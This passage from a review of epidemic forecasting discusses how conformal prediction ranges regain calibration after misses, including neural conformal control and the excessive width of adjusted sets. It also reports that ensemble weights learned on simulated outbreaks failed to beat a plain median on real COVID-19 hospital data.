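After the first few weeks of an outbreak, the forecaster can compare the ranges with local outcomes. Methods that adjust a conformal range after each miss will eventually reach the right average coverage, but that guarantee can take years to become useful. How quickly coverage recovers in practice has to be measured in experiments.

Li and Rodríguez tried to speed up the recovery with a method they call neural conformal control. Simple adjustment rules only react to hits and misses. Here a neural network predicts how large the next error will be from past errors, past ranges, past misses and any other useful data, such as which region the forecast is for. The method then adds a correction $\Delta$, which changes after each outcome:

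$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(\overline{\mathrm{err}}_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{err}}_t$ is the share of misses over a recent window, $\alpha$ is the target share and $\eta$ is the step size. Because the update uses this recent average instead of only the latest hit or miss, the correction hardly moves when the ranges are already about right. The network can also learn from other regions, for example, that errors grow when admissions climb, and so widen the range before the first local miss.

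Neural conformal control was compared with four other conformal methods on five datasets, including flu and COVID-19. It had the best calibration on all five, except in the longest forecasts for electricity demand and computer servers. It also rarely produced inconsistent ranges, such as a 50% range wider than the 95% one. Because of this fault, conformal PID control, one of the fast-adapting methods, produced no usable set of ranges for flu. However, neural conformal control gave wider ranges than the other methods on some datasets, and its results were sensitive to the settings.

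In the most relevant test, Li and Rodríguez trained the new method on only the ten weeks before the 2021–22 respiratory season, then forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions for 28 weeks. From the sixth week, they plotted the average calibration error since the start of the test. The new method's error soon fell below 0.1, while the other methods' errors were still high in week ten. By the rough conversion used above, an error of 0.1 would correspond to a 95% range that contains about 85% of outcomes.

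This is encouraging, because a model with ten weeks of training data is close to what a health agency would have early in an outbreak. But the plot leaves out the first five weeks, when an agency would have the least data. COVID-19 had also been circulating in every region for more than a year, and the method could learn from all of them at once. For a town with the first cases in its country, the method would have no neighbouring regions with earlier cases to learn from.

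Restoring coverage can also make prediction sets too wide to be useful. On the supply-chain tasks, Lee applied the adjustment method of Gibbs and Candès, which raised coverage by between 47 and 72 percentage points on the three tasks that had failed worst. For one of these, the adjusted sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Lee judged that only one of the three models was still usable, with sets of about 30% of 45 possible answers. Frequent retraining raised coverage less, by about 19 points for one task and from 0% to only 2.2% for another. The epidemic equivalent of the widest sets would be a range that contains the outcome but runs from no cases to most of the town infected. That might well be an accurate summary of what anyone knows, but it wouldn't help a hospital decide how many beds to prepare.

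#### Practising on simulated outbreaks

Forecasters can use simulated outbreaks to learn how to weight models before they have real local outcomes. Béchade and colleagues used half of their simulated outbreaks to learn which models did best at each stage of an epidemic, as measured by the current reproduction number. They then built an ensemble whose weights change with that number. It had the best average rank for WIS on the other half of the outbreaks, just ahead of the plain median of the 14 models.

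The advantage disappeared on real data. The researchers used the weights learned from the simulations to forecast the number of COVID-19 hospital patients in Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States in 2020. The plain median had the better average rank for WIS at both 7 and 14 days. The adaptive ensemble beat it in only 27% of 7-day forecasts and 40% of 14-day forecasts.

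The individual models also looked better on simulated outbreaks than on real data. Two weeks ahead, 8 of the 13 models had smaller percentage errors on the simulated outbreaks than the simple average of the past week, but only 1 did on the real data. This is likely partly because several of the models use transmission equations similar to the simulator's, and because the simulated hospitals reported every patient without delay. The simulated outbreaks were also split at random into practice and test sets, so each test outbreak probably closely resembled some of the practice ones.

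Béchade and colleagues scored the forecast ranges with the weighted interval score (WIS) but didn't report coverage, so their results can't show whether training on simulated outbreaks improves calibration. A clear advantage of simulators over historical records is that they can produce hundreds of first arrivals, including those that die out after one or two cases. A test of whether these examples help would have to keep the low counts that this study removed.
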